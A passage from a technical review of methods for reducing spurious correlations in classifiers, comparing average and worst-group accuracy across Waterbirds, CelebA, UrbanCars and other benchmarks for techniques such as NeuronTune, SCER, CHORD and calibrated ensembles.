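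They found the same unevenness in neural networks. In one experiment, a small network predicted from CelebA photographs whether a person wears lipstick, with wearing earrings as the spurious attribute. The full model received the earrings label as an extra input. Only 1,000 photographs had labels. The last column of the table shows a fix that uses unlabelled photographs.

| Group | Share of data | Full model | Core model | Core model, self-trained |
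|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Average | | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Deleting the earrings input lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point and raised worst-group accuracy by 25.8, a loss of only 0.04 points of average accuracy per point gained in the worst group. Accuracy for people who wear both fell by 10.9 points, much more than the average. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments, replacing 17 identity terms with a placeholder lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments containing the word "gay" and rose by 19 on non-toxic comments containing it.

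The repair is a form of self-training:

1. Train the full model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict labels for a large set of unlabelled examples whose spurious feature is known.
3. Train a model without the spurious feature on both sets.

In the linear case, with enough unlabelled examples, the new model makes the same predictions as the full model. It learns from the unlabelled data how z determines s, and replaces ws with wβ*·z. It therefore keeps the full model's accuracy, but its predictions no longer change when only s changes.

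On CelebA, self-training recovered 0.7 points of the one point of average accuracy that had been lost, and it lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.4 points. This is better than the theory predicts, since a self-trained model that made the same predictions as the full model would also have had its worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. The results of a second experiment were closer to the theory. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the model had to identify the left one, which the right one matched 90% of the time. Deleting the label of the right digit lowered average accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% and raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53.4% to 64.1%. Self-training restored the average to 92.7%, but accuracy on mismatched pairs fell to 56.7%. The labels in step 2 come from a model that relies on the spurious feature, so the new model can learn to rely on it too.

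The gap between the full and core models on these digits shrank as the number of labelled examples grew. This kind of loss comes from scarce data, so more examples can remove it. The loss in the blurred-bird example would remain no matter how many images were available.

### Switching off latent dimensions

In a deep network the background is rarely a separate input that someone could delete, so a method has to find it in the embedding first. NeuronTune, the method of Zheng and colleagues, looks for it in the network's mistakes:

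1. Train a network with ERM and freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Run held-out images through it, and divide the images of each class into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. For each latent dimension i and class y, compute the score δ = (median size of the activation on wrong predictions) − (median size on correct predictions).
4. Set a dimension to zero if δ is above zero for any class.
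5. Refit the last layer on class-balanced batches. Repeat the procedure, and keep the version in which the sizes of all the δ scores add up to the largest total.

The waterbirds that an ERM model misclassifies are mostly on land, so a dimension that is more active on the misclassified waterbirds probably responds to land. The misclassified landbirds reveal the dimensions for water in the same way.

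Zheng and colleagues expect average accuracy to fall slightly. In their linear model, refitting the last layer leaves the total weight on the spurious feature unchanged and brings the weight on the core feature closer to its ideal value. The classifier then relies less on water relative to the bird, so it may miss a few waterbirds on water. They say the loss arises mainly when images with the same background but different birds lie close together in latent space. In the parallelogram model, this corresponds to a short core difference, which also made the trade-off larger.

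| Dataset | ERM: average | Worst | NeuronTune: average | Worst | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 72.6 | 94.4 | 92.2 | 0.15 |
| CelebA | 95.6 | 47.2 | 92.0 | 83.1 | 0.10 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 81.1 | 72.1 | 0.31 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 | 57.4 | 89.2 | 82.4 | 0.14 |

These rates are similar to those of last-layer retraining with group labels. A second version refits the last layer on half of the validation data instead of the training data. On CelebA it reaches 90.3% average and 87.3% worst-group accuracy, losing another 1.7 points on the average and gaining 4.2 on the worst group. On ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad object classes, average accuracy rose from 90.8% with ERM to 93.7%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that mislead standard classifiers, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 37.3%.

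Only part of the gain comes from switching off dimensions. When Zheng and colleagues refitted the last layer on class-balanced batches and left every dimension on, worst-group accuracy was 81.5% on CivilComments and 82.7% on Waterbirds. Switching off dimensions then added 0.9 and 9.5 points, respectively. On CelebA, where refitting alone gave 53.9%, it added 29.2 points. The choice of images used to find the network's mistakes also matters. When step 2 used training images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 78.0%, because the network had memorized many of them and made few informative errors.

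Weakening the dimensions instead of switching them off might sacrifice less average accuracy. Zheng and colleagues tried this on CelebA with the second version.

| Factor applied to the selected dimensions | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (switched off) | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| 0.2 | 93.8 | 71.5 |
| 0.6 | 93.8 | 72.9 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 93.9 | 73.0 |

Multiplying a spurious dimension by 0.2 has almost no effect, probably because refitting the last layer can make that dimension's weight five times as large. Methods that refit the last layer therefore can't use such a factor to choose a point between keeping the dimension and removing it.

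### Editing a single weight

Changing the last layer directly avoids this problem, because no later training can undo the change. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) alters just one weight per class. To find that weight, the method copies the network and trains a new last layer on the copy to recognize the spurious feature, such as gender or a water background. It then scores every connection in that layer. A connection scores high if it carries strong activations for the spurious feature and few other classes activate it. It also scores high if changing it would strongly affect the loss.

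They edit the same connection in the original network. If w is the weight vector of a class and w_j the chosen weight, the new value is

w_j′ = r × [−(‖w‖² − w_j² + 1) / w_j] + (1 − r) × w_j.

The neutralization rate r runs from 0 (no change) to 1. At r = 1, the plane that represents the class's score is perpendicular to its original position. The edit can change a weight drastically. If the squared length of w is 1 and w_j is 0.1, r = 1 would change w_j to −19.9, and even r = 0.13 would change it to −2.5.

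Hakemi and colleagues report worst-group accuracy and its gap to the average, so the averages below are sums of the two.

| Dataset | ERM: average | Worst | After the edit: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 99.7 | 75.3 | 95.1 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | 95.9 | 48.8 | 90.3 | 84.9 |
| MetaShift | 72.9 | 62.1 | 78.4 | 78.3 |

On CelebA the edit loses 5.6 points of average accuracy and gains 36.1 points on the worst group, or 0.16 points lost per point gained. The ERM average of 99.7% on Waterbirds is very unlikely to be right, because with 75.3% on the worst group the model would have to make almost no mistakes in the other three. Other papers report an average of 97 to 98% for ERM, and with that baseline the edit would lose 2 or 3 points of average accuracy on Waterbirds.

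If r is too large, another group becomes the worst and worst-group accuracy falls again. On MetaShift, the worst group changed from dogs to cats, and still larger rates ruined the model. The best rate was 13 for Waterbirds and 65 for CelebA (presumably percentages), but no more than 2% for MetaShift. Hakemi and colleagues search for the best rate by repeatedly halving the range. They treat r as too large when average accuracy falls a lot compared with the gain in worst-group accuracy, or when the worst group changes. This rule requires knowing the group accuracies, so the method needs some group labels even though the paper's comparison lists it as using none.

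Part of the effect may be a shift in the decision threshold. A ResNet-50's embedding contains no negative numbers, so a more negative weight lowers the class score for every image in which that dimension is active. In this version of MetaShift, all test images show shelves, and the two groups are the two classes. Moving the threshold alone could therefore raise both average and worst-group accuracy until cats and dogs are classified equally well. The best edit came close to that point, with a gap of 0.1 points between the classes.

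The method also depends on finding a dimension that carries little besides the spurious feature. In a test on handwritten digits, Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to separate odd from even numbers and then tried to erase one digit at a time. They could not fully erase the 3, and suspect this is because it shares its features with the 8.

### Penalizing the spurious direction during training

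If the spurious feature has no dimension of its own, retraining the whole network may separate it from the core features. SCER, by Park and colleagues, does this with the two terms of their formula for worst-group error. At each training step it estimates the mean embedding of every group, computes the core and spurious differences, and minimizes

worst-group loss + λ_spur × cor(w, Δ_spur)‖Δ_spur‖ − λ_core × cor(w, Δ_core)‖Δ_core‖.

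The network can lower the spurious term by moving the embeddings of the same bird on different backgrounds closer together, or by making the last layer's weights less aligned with the difference between them. The core term rewards the network for separating different birds on the same background. In practice, SCER uses the absolute value of each coordinate of the differences. This discards their signs, so the penalty only loosely matches the error formula. SCER needs group labels for the training data.

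SCER reduces to GroupDRO when both λ values are zero, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the penalty. Each cell gives average and worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.1 / 69.1 | 88.8 / 78.6 | 92.1 / 91.2 |
| CelebA | 95.1 / 62.6 | 91.4 / 89.0 | 92.7 / 91.4 |
| MetaShift | 91.3 / 82.6 | 91.0 / 85.6 | 91.6 / 86.7 |
| CivilComments | 85.4 / 63.7 | 81.8 / 70.6 | 81.7 / 74.0 |
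| MultiNLI | 80.9 / 66.8 | 81.1 / 76.0 | 80.4 / 76.8 |

On CelebA, the penalty raises both average and worst-group accuracy, leaving average accuracy 2.4 points below ERM's instead of 3.7. On CivilComments it raises only worst-group accuracy, and on MultiNLI it lowers average accuracy by nearly as much as it raises worst-group accuracy. The large improvement on Waterbirds is less informative, because GroupDRO reaches 86 to 91% worst-group accuracy in other comparisons.

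The penalty helped most when minority examples were very rare. Park and colleagues trained on coloured digits in which colour agreed with the label 99% of the time. GroupDRO reached 50.3% average and 38.7% worst-group accuracy, while SCER reached 61.0% and 56.0%. When they left one minority group out of training, worst-group accuracy was 44.1% with GroupDRO and 59.6% with SCER. Reweighting can't give weight to a group that has no examples, but a penalty on the spurious difference can still use the background difference in the other class.

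Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, use a simpler penalty, which they add to the loss of an existing method:

penalty = (1/C) Σ_c ‖μ_c,1 − μ_c,0‖² / d.

C is the number of classes, d is the number of latent dimensions, and μ_c,1 and μ_c,0 are the mean embeddings of class c with and without the spurious attribute. The penalty is zero when the two means coincide in every class. In the parallelogram model, Δ_spur is then zero and no last layer could use the background. The penalty has no core term and does not depend on the last layer. Halving every embedding and doubling the last layer's weights therefore reduces the penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction. Deng and colleagues point out this weakness in the measure they use to check that the penalty works.

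| Method | UrbanCars: average | Worst | Waterbirds: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.5 | 56.7 | 91.2 | 79.0 |
| ERM + penalty | 96.4 | 82.7 | 94.0 | 83.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2 | 67.7 | 91.9 | 79.4 |
| Learning from Failure + penalty | 97.4 | 85.6 | 92.7 | 86.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 86.8 | 78.1 | 93.3 | 91.3 |
| Last-layer retraining + penalty | 88.4 | 83.9 | 93.0 | 91.4 |

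On UrbanCars, adding the penalty to ERM lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 26.0, a loss of 0.04 points of average accuracy per point gained on the worst group. The average there is accuracy on data like the training data, which is the kind that usually falls. Compared with ERM with the penalty, last-layer retraining without it was 9.6 points lower on average and 4.6 points lower on the worst group. On Waterbirds, the averages are too low to have been weighted by each group's share of the training data, so their rise with the penalty is little evidence about accuracy on data like the training data. For GroupDRO on UrbanCars, the paper prints identical figures for average and worst-group accuracy, including the standard deviations, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

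In a larger experiment, half of the ImageNet training images had an added watermark. Compared with ERM, the penalty raised accuracy under the watermark shift from 52.6% to 75.6% and left accuracy on clean images at 76.0%. Accuracy on clean images was unlikely to fall, because they have no watermark that could have helped the ERM model.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether robustness lies in the embedding or only in the last layer. They froze networks trained on CelebA and fitted new last layers on the ordinary, unbalanced training data.

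| Network | Worst group, new last layer | Accuracy at predicting gender from the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 40.7 | 92.5 |
| GroupDRO + penalty | 64.1 | 72.2 |

With its original last layer, the GroupDRO network had reached 86.3% on the worst group. With the new one, it did no better than an ERM network's 40.0%. GroupDRO had apparently left most of the information about gender in the embedding. The penalty removed part of it, but 72.2% is still well above chance, because two groups can have the same mean and differ in other ways. Deng and colleagues warn that a change in training procedure may explain some of the drop, and that results on other tasks were mixed. Like SCER, the penalty requires attribute labels for the training data.

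### Frozen models with two spurious features

Large pretrained models are often too expensive to retrain, so many methods change only the models' embeddings. Mertia and colleagues tested four such methods on UrbanCars, using embeddings from a frozen CLIP model. RoboShot, PRISM and PRISM-mini use a language model to list attributes that might be spurious for the given classes, represent those attributes as directions in CLIP's latent space, and remove the directions from the image embeddings. With FairerCLIP, the user names the spurious attribute instead. After each correction, Mertia and colleagues fitted a linear classifier.

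| Method | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.2 | 38.7 |
| PRISM | 61.5 | 3.2 |
| PRISM, true attributes supplied | 67.9 | 17.7 |
| RoboShot | 72.4 | 8.1 |
| FairerCLIP | 50.8 | 8.1 |
| PRISM-mini | 73.8 | 11.3 |
| PRISM-mini, true attributes supplied | 76.6 | 21.0 |

All four methods lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. One cause was that the language model had to infer the spurious attributes from the class names. It could be inferred from these that city cars appear in front of buildings, but not that the dataset's makers had pasted an object into the image as a second spurious feature. Supplying both true attributes helped, but the results stayed below those of the uncorrected classifier.

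Mertia and colleagues attribute the remaining failure to the overlap between the two spurious directions. Removing one leaves part of the other behind, and the classifier comes to rely on what is left. Khani and Liang's regression shows how this can happen. If two spurious features each equal 1 in the only training example, the model gives each a weight of ⅔. Deleting one raises the other's weight to 1. In their lipstick experiment, removing hair colour as an input lowered accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%.

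But overlap between two spurious features can't be the whole explanation. On Waterbirds, which has only one spurious feature, the uncorrected classifier reached 73.7% worst-group accuracy, while the four methods reached 60.9% to 70.6%. Removing a direction derived from text probably also removes information about the bird or the car, as Mertia and colleagues suggest. PRISM did beat the uncorrected classifier on two other datasets, so the damage depends on the data.

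Their own method needs no description of the spurious features. It relies on the observation that images of different classes lie unusually close together when they share a spurious feature. Of all 16 million pairs of training images from different classes, 18.1% share a background or an object. Among the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% do. The method has four steps:

1. Select the pairs of images from different classes whose cosine similarity is above a threshold.
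2. Select a similar number of pairs from the same class whose similarity is below another threshold.
3. Learn a matrix W that pushes the first kind of pair apart and pulls the second kind together, each only up to a fixed margin.
4. Multiply all embeddings by W and fit a linear classifier.

Overall accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 81.2% to 90.6%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 38.7% to 81.2%. Both kinds of pairs were needed. In a separate comparison, worst-group accuracy was 83.9% with both, 48.4% with only the pairs pushed apart, and 6.5% with only the pairs pulled together.

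Applying a matrix and then a linear classifier is equivalent to applying a single linear classifier to the original embeddings, apart from any rescaling of their lengths. The frozen embeddings must therefore have already allowed a much better linear classifier than the one ordinary training found. This supports the earlier evidence that many failures come from the last layer.

The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 496 images, with 62 in each of eight groups, so overall accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies. This mean tends to rise with worst-group accuracy, so the result does not show that the method avoids a loss in average accuracy when groups are weighted as in the training data. Deng and colleagues do measure average accuracy on the training mix, which is why their ERM model averages 97.5% on UrbanCars. With only 62 images per group, the standard error of the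 81.2% is about 5 points, which is small compared with the gain of 42.

### Testing a candidate before using it

The text-based methods remove whatever direction the language model or the user names, without checking that removing it helps. CHORD, by Li and colleagues, also keeps the encoder frozen but does check this. It builds on NSF, an earlier method from *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) designed to find minority images from a single latent space.

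NSF marks every image that lies closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of its own. In a simple model where the core feature is ±1 and the spurious feature is ±B, this rule marks exactly the minority images if (2ρ − 1)B² > 1, where ρ is the share of images in which the two features agree. At 95% agreement, the spurious feature needs to be only about 5% stronger than the core feature. Below this threshold, the rule marks nothing.

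Next, NSF computes the mean of the marked images and the mean of the unmarked images in each class, and takes their midpoint. The midpoint weights both groups equally, so it no longer leans towards the majority background. NSF then learns a scaling factor for each latent dimension to move all images towards the midpoint of their class. This shrinks the dimensions that vary mainly with background and keeps those that separate the classes. Finally, NSF refits the last layer on equal numbers of minority and majority images.

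The choice of midpoint strongly affects average accuracy. On Waterbirds, Li and colleagues replaced the marked and unmarked images with random ones, so the target became the ordinary class mean.

| Waterbirds | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3 | 72.6 |
| Random images | 90.6 | 74.0 |
| Marked and unmarked images | 95.7 | 91.1 |

With random images, average accuracy fell by 6.7 points and worst-group accuracy rose by 1.4, which is close to levelling down. Using the correct midpoint avoided most of the loss in average accuracy and gave much higher worst-group accuracy.

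The marks are noisy when the background is mixed with other variation in the latent space. CHORD therefore uses other pretrained networks, in which the background may stand out more clearly, to find additional images that might belong to a minority. It tests these candidates in the latent space of the model it is correcting, and keeps an image only if the scaling moves it back to its own class. The other networks are not used after training.

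The test limits the harm from bad candidates. In an experiment on CelebA, Li and colleagues added one set of candidates from CLIP. Worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with or without the test when they used the original candidates, but with random candidates it was 77.1% without the test and 83.4% with it. Good candidates still matter. When all six additional networks supplied random candidates, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%.

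CHORD improves on NSF in both average and worst-group accuracy on three of the four standard benchmarks. On CelebA, average accuracy rises from 88.7% to 90.8% and worst-group accuracy from 84.3% to 89.1%. Waterbirds is the exception, where average accuracy is 0.2 points lower and worst-group accuracy is 2.0 points higher. Better identification of the minority images recovered some of the average accuracy that NSF had lost, but both methods still have lower average accuracy than ERM.

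The loss in average accuracy also depends on the network. With a vision transformer on CelebA, CHORD's average is 3.0 points below ERM's and its worst-group accuracy is 47.6 points above. It therefore loses 0.06 points of average accuracy for each point gained in the worst group, compared with 0.12 for the ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, the transformer's average rises from 92.9% to 96.6% and its worst-group accuracy from 79.0% to 89.4%. The ERM transformer averaged 4.4 points less than the ERM ResNet-50, so it was probably well short of the best average its features allowed. CHORD can correct such a shortfall only if the frozen embedding already contains the core features, because it cannot add features the encoder never learned.

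## Decision rules that differ between inputs

Most of the methods so far change how much the background counts, and they apply the same rule to every image. A model that used the background only where it helps would avoid the trade-off, but telling whether the background misleads requires knowing the label. For example, a photograph of a bird on land belongs to a minority group only if the bird is a waterbird.

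A rule can still depend on what the image reveals, such as the background and how clearly the bird is visible. In the blurred-bird example, the model with the highest average accuracy relied on the background only for blurred images, and it still classified only 80% of minority images correctly. Rules that differ between inputs may therefore improve the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy, but they won't eliminate it.

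### A separate threshold for each background

In the Gaussian example, each class mean lies 1.5 standard deviations from the boundary along both the core direction (the bird) and the spurious direction (the background), and 95% of the images belong to majority groups. A linear rule that uses the background shifts the threshold for the bird in proportion to the image's spurious coordinate. That coordinate varies between photographs with the same background, which adds noise to the decision.

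Suppose instead that the model receives the true background with each image. It can then ignore the spurious coordinate and apply one of two thresholds to the core coordinate. If each threshold favours the usual class for that background by t standard deviations, the accuracies are

majority accuracy = Φ(1.5 + t),  minority accuracy = Φ(1.5 − t).

Average accuracy is highest at t = ln(19)/3 = 0.98, where 19 is the ratio of majority to minority images. The table compares the two kinds of rule at the same worst-group accuracy.

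| Worst-group accuracy | Average, one linear rule | Average, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| 90.0 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| 85.0 | 96.2 | 96.9 |
| 80.0 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| 74.4 | 96.6 | 97.8 |
| 69.8 | 96.6 | 97.9 |

Using a separate threshold for each background raises the highest possible average accuracy from 96.6% to 97.9%, but minority accuracy is then only 69.8%. At a worst-group accuracy of 90%, the gain in average accuracy shrinks to 0.2 points. The highest accuracy that all groups can share stays at 93.3%, because waterbirds and landbirds on the same background still overlap along the core direction.

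Separate thresholds help more when the model's weights are poor. The ERM weights in this example point 32 degrees away from the core direction and give 68.0% minority accuracy. Keeping those weights and using one well-chosen threshold per background would give an accuracy of Φ(1.5 cos 32°) = 89.8% in every group. Gaining the remaining 3.5 points would require rotating the weights to the core direction.

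Seo and Han tested this on real images with a version of their class-specific scaling that chooses separate factors for each value of the spurious attribute. Since the attribute of a new image is unknown, they train a second classifier to estimate it. Applied to an ERM model, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 82.8% and 81.6% for a single factor and 88.4% and 88.0% for GroupDRO. The improvement over a single factor makes sense on Waterbirds, where the odds against "waterbird" are high on land and low on water, so cancelling both takes two factors.

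The attribute classifier needs few labels. On CelebA, Seo and Han trained it on 0.1% of the training images, or about 163 faces, and it classified gender with 92.6% accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 88.4% and average accuracy 92.4%, slightly below the 89.1% and 93.1% reached with labels for all training images. The search for the scaling factors still uses group labels in the validation set.

### Scaling by cluster

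Seo and Han also propose a version that doesn't estimate the attribute, which they call instance-wise robust scaling:

1. Compute the embeddings of the validation images and group them into 20 clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of 20 centres.
2. Search for the best class factors within each cluster.
3. Assign each test image to its nearest cluster and apply that cluster's factors.

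If the clusters separate land from water, this is close to having one threshold per background. The table shows results with factors chosen for worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds: average | Worst | CelebA: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.2 | 76.3 | 95.5 | 34.5 |
| ERM, one set of factors | 97.2 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 82.1 |
| ERM, factors per cluster | 94.1 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 87.2 |
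| GroupDRO | 95.8 | 88.0 | 93.2 | 88.4 |
| GroupDRO, factors per cluster | 96.0 | 90.8 | 93.5 | 90.0 |

(For ERM with one set of factors on CelebA, the paper's main table gives 82.8%.)

On Waterbirds, clustering raises ERM's best worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to 89.3% and lowers average accuracy by 3.1 points, or 0.40 points for each point of worst-group accuracy gained. Seo and Han describe the method as improving both accuracies, but for ERM the two improvements come from different factors. When they chose the factors for average accuracy, average accuracy was 97.5% and worst-group accuracy was 77.6%. With GroupDRO, a single set of factors improves both, although the gains in average accuracy are smaller than the variation between training runs.

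Robust coverage, which measures the whole trade-off curve, gives a clearer comparison. For ERM on Waterbirds, it rises from 76.1% with one set of factors to 83.4% with clusters, close to the 84.4% obtained by estimating the background. On CelebA, it rises only from 83.0% to 83.4%, whereas estimating gender gives 87.6%. The clusters may match the backgrounds in Waterbirds better than they match gender in CelebA, where faces also vary in many other ways. On CivilComments, one set of factors raised worst-group accuracy by 11.0 points, and clustering added another 1.5.

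The method needs more labelled validation data than a single set of factors does. In a separate experiment, it reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy with the full CelebA validation set, 84.4% with 10% of the set, and only 60.4% with 1%, where the standard deviation was 14.4 points. A single set of factors still reached 79.2% with 1%. The method does worse there because 1% of the set leaves only about ten faces per cluster, and most clusters then contain no blond men.

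### Combining a standard and a robust model

Another approach is to keep two models, one that uses the spurious feature and one that mostly avoids it, and combine their answers for each input. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, do this without any data from the new conditions:

1. Train a standard model with ERM and a robust model with some other method.
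2. Divide each model's class scores by a constant, its temperature. Choose the constant so that the model's average confidence on validation data like the training data equals its accuracy there.
3. For each new input, average the two models' probabilities and predict the class with the highest result.

Step 2, called calibration, is meant to keep an overconfident model from dominating the average, because networks are often overconfident. With two classes, averaging the probabilities means following whichever model is more confident about that input. If the standard model gives 90% to "waterbird" and the robust model gives 70% to "landbird", the ensemble predicts "waterbird".

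Kumar and colleagues prove that the combination is optimal on familiar data if both models are calibrated, the classes are equally common, and the two models' outputs are independent given the label. The proof adds log probabilities instead of averaging probabilities, but both methods predict the same class when there are only two classes.

They tested the method on 11 natural shifts, in which the new data came from different places, contained different subtypes of a class, or had a different visual style. One task was to recognize brown bears and polar bears as bears after training on black bears and sloth bears. The robust models came from several methods, such as training only the last layer of a pretrained network.

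| Model | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

The ensemble was more accurate than either model alone on both familiar and shifted data. The researchers also compared it on three of the datasets with a self-training method that uses extra unlabelled examples. The ensemble was more accurate on familiar data in all three and on shifted data in one. However, it has to run two models for every input.

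Combining the models works on these shifts because the spurious feature mostly weakens or disappears. A polar bear has no shaggy mane, so a standard model that recognizes sloth bears by their manes ideally favors no class strongly, and the robust model determines the prediction. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ensemble is at least as accurate as both models if the spurious feature is missing or the evidence in both models is weakened equally.

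In a minority group, by contrast, the spurious feature is present and points to the wrong label. Suppose a photograph shows a waterbird on land. The robust model assigns 90% to "waterbird", but the standard model relies on the background and assigns 95% to "landbird", so the ensemble is wrong. For this kind of shift, Kumar and colleagues prove that the ensemble's accuracy lies between the two models' accuracies.

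Suppose that, in the Gaussian example, the robust model uses only the core coordinate and the standard model uses only the true background. Adding their calibrated log-odds moves the threshold by ln(19)/3, which gives the rule in the last row of the first table. The robust model alone has 93.3% accuracy in every group, and the standard model alone has 95% average accuracy and 0% minority accuracy. The ensemble has 97.9% average accuracy and 69.8% minority accuracy. An ensemble that is optimal for the training mix therefore loses minority accuracy for the same reason that ERM does.

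The experiments on this case used three of the datasets, with GroupDRO as the robust model. In CivilComments, the spurious attribute was whether a comment mentions a Christian identity.

| Dataset | Standard: average | Worst | Robust: average | Worst | Ensemble: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3 | 60.4 | 93.2 | 88.1 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.9 | 65.5 | 81.5 | 77.4 | 82.8 |
| CivilComments | 92.8 | 56.8 | 86.3 | 84.2 | 91.4 |

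On all three, the ensemble's worst-group accuracy was between those of the two models. The averages that Kumar and colleagues report with and without these datasets imply a mean of about 75.4% for the ensemble, compared with 60.9% for the standard models and 83.2% for the robust ones. There is no reason to use the ensemble on Waterbirds, since the robust model is better on both measures. Its average there is probably a raw test average.

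A rule that follows the more confident model can fail even when the models are calibrated on familiar data. On the worst group of CivilComments, the standard model was right 56.8% of the time but had an average confidence of 80.1%. The robust model was right 84.2% of the time with almost the same average confidence, 80.4%. Confidence therefore gives the rule little basis for choosing the more accurate model on this group.

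The ensemble still does better than choosing between the two models at random. Randomly sending 65% of inputs to the robust model would give a mean worst-group accuracy of at least about 75.4% on the three datasets, and a mean average accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 89.0% for the ensemble. The ensemble may therefore be useful on MultiNLI or CivilComments when a worst-group accuracy below the robust model's is acceptable.

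### Relearning the spurious feature in new data

A calibrated ensemble assumes that the background means the same in new data as it did in training. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, drop this assumption and relearn the meaning of the spurious feature from unlabelled new data. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), trains on several datasets, called domains, in which the spurious correlation differs in strength:

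1. Learn stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in all training domains, and unstable features, whose relation to the label changes.
2. Train a classifier on the stable features and calibrate it.
3. In the new domain, use this classifier to give each unlabelled image a provisional label (a pseudo-label).
4. Train a new classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features, and correct its probabilities for errors in the pseudo-labels.
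5. Add the evidence from both classifiers.

The correction in step 4 is

P(label 1 | u) = [P(pseudo-label 1 | u) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where u is the unstable feature, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of correct pseudo-labels in classes 0 and 1. The stable classifier's own probabilities are enough to estimate these shares.

For example, suppose the stable feature is a digit's shape, which predicts the class correctly 75% of the time, and 90% of red digits in the new domain belong to class 1. If the method draws pseudo-labels at random according to the shape classifier's probabilities, 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them are correct. Among red digits, only 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 60% get pseudo-label 1. The correction gives (0.6 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 90%, the true value. Pseudo-labels from a weak classifier can therefore train a stronger one, although in this case they require roughly four times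 as much data as true labels would.

In Eastwood and colleagues' main experiment with coloured digits, the new domain reversed the relation between colour and label. ERM's accuracy was 27.9%. SFB reached 70.6% with its stable features alone and 88.1% after adapting to the new domain, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on true labels from that domain. A second experiment varied how often the relation between colour and label matched the one in training.

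| Colour agrees with label | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.5 | 88.5 | 52.5 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| IRM | 70.6 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| SFB | 100.0 | 90.5 | 69.2 | 88.7 | 98.9 |

Across all 11 domains in this experiment, SFB had a mean accuracy of 80.7% and a lowest accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 70.0% and 69.4% for IRM, and 52.5% and 7.6% for ERM. SFB's mean was therefore 10.7 points higher than IRM's, while its accuracy in the worst domain was only one point lower.

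These are accuracies per domain, and the paper does not report worst-group accuracy within a domain. Given the experiment's design, it would probably be very low where colour is informative. In the domain where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, colour is stronger evidence than shape, so the most accurate rule always predicts the opposite of the label that colour indicates. This rule is right on 90% of the digits and wrong on the 10% whose colour agrees with the label, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

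SFB adapts to the mix of groups in the new data to maximize average accuracy on that mix. On images with balanced backgrounds, like the Waterbirds test set, an ideal version would learn to ignore the background. In the Gaussian example, it would have 93.3% accuracy in every group. On new images with the training mix, it would return to 97.9% average and 69.8% minority accuracy. Adapting to the mix removes the loss from not knowing it in advance, but it doesn't help someone who wants high minority accuracy when minority images are rare.

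The guarantee also requires a good deal:

- The stable features must exist, and the training domains must differ enough to reveal them.
- They must carry some information about the label in the new domain, and their classifier must be calibrated.
- The stable and unstable features must be independent given the label and the domain.
- There must be enough unlabelled data from the new domain.

Independence would fail if, for instance, poor light obscured both the bird and the background. But the method may tolerate some violations. On simulated data that violated independence, adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. On PACS, adaptation added 2 to 3 points in each of the four image styles. On tissue images from different hospitals, SFB did about as well as ERM and IRM.

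The quality of the pseudo-labels matters most. On the coloured digits, one round without correction or calibration gave 78.0% accuracy, and adding both raised it to 84.9%. Repeating the procedure three times raised it further to 88.1%, although the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover repeated rounds. Pseudo-labels from a model that relies on the spurious feature can lower accuracy. In the domain with 0% agreement, retraining all layers of the ERM model on its own pseudo-labels reduced its accuracy from 7.6% to 0.0%.

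### Routing images through a tree

The last approach tries to find the groups during training and build them into the network. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, call their version a neural classification tree. It needs no group labels for training or validation:

1. Train a network with one output per class.
2. Split each class into an "easy" branch, with the training images that the network classifies correctly, and a "hard" branch, with those it gets wrong.
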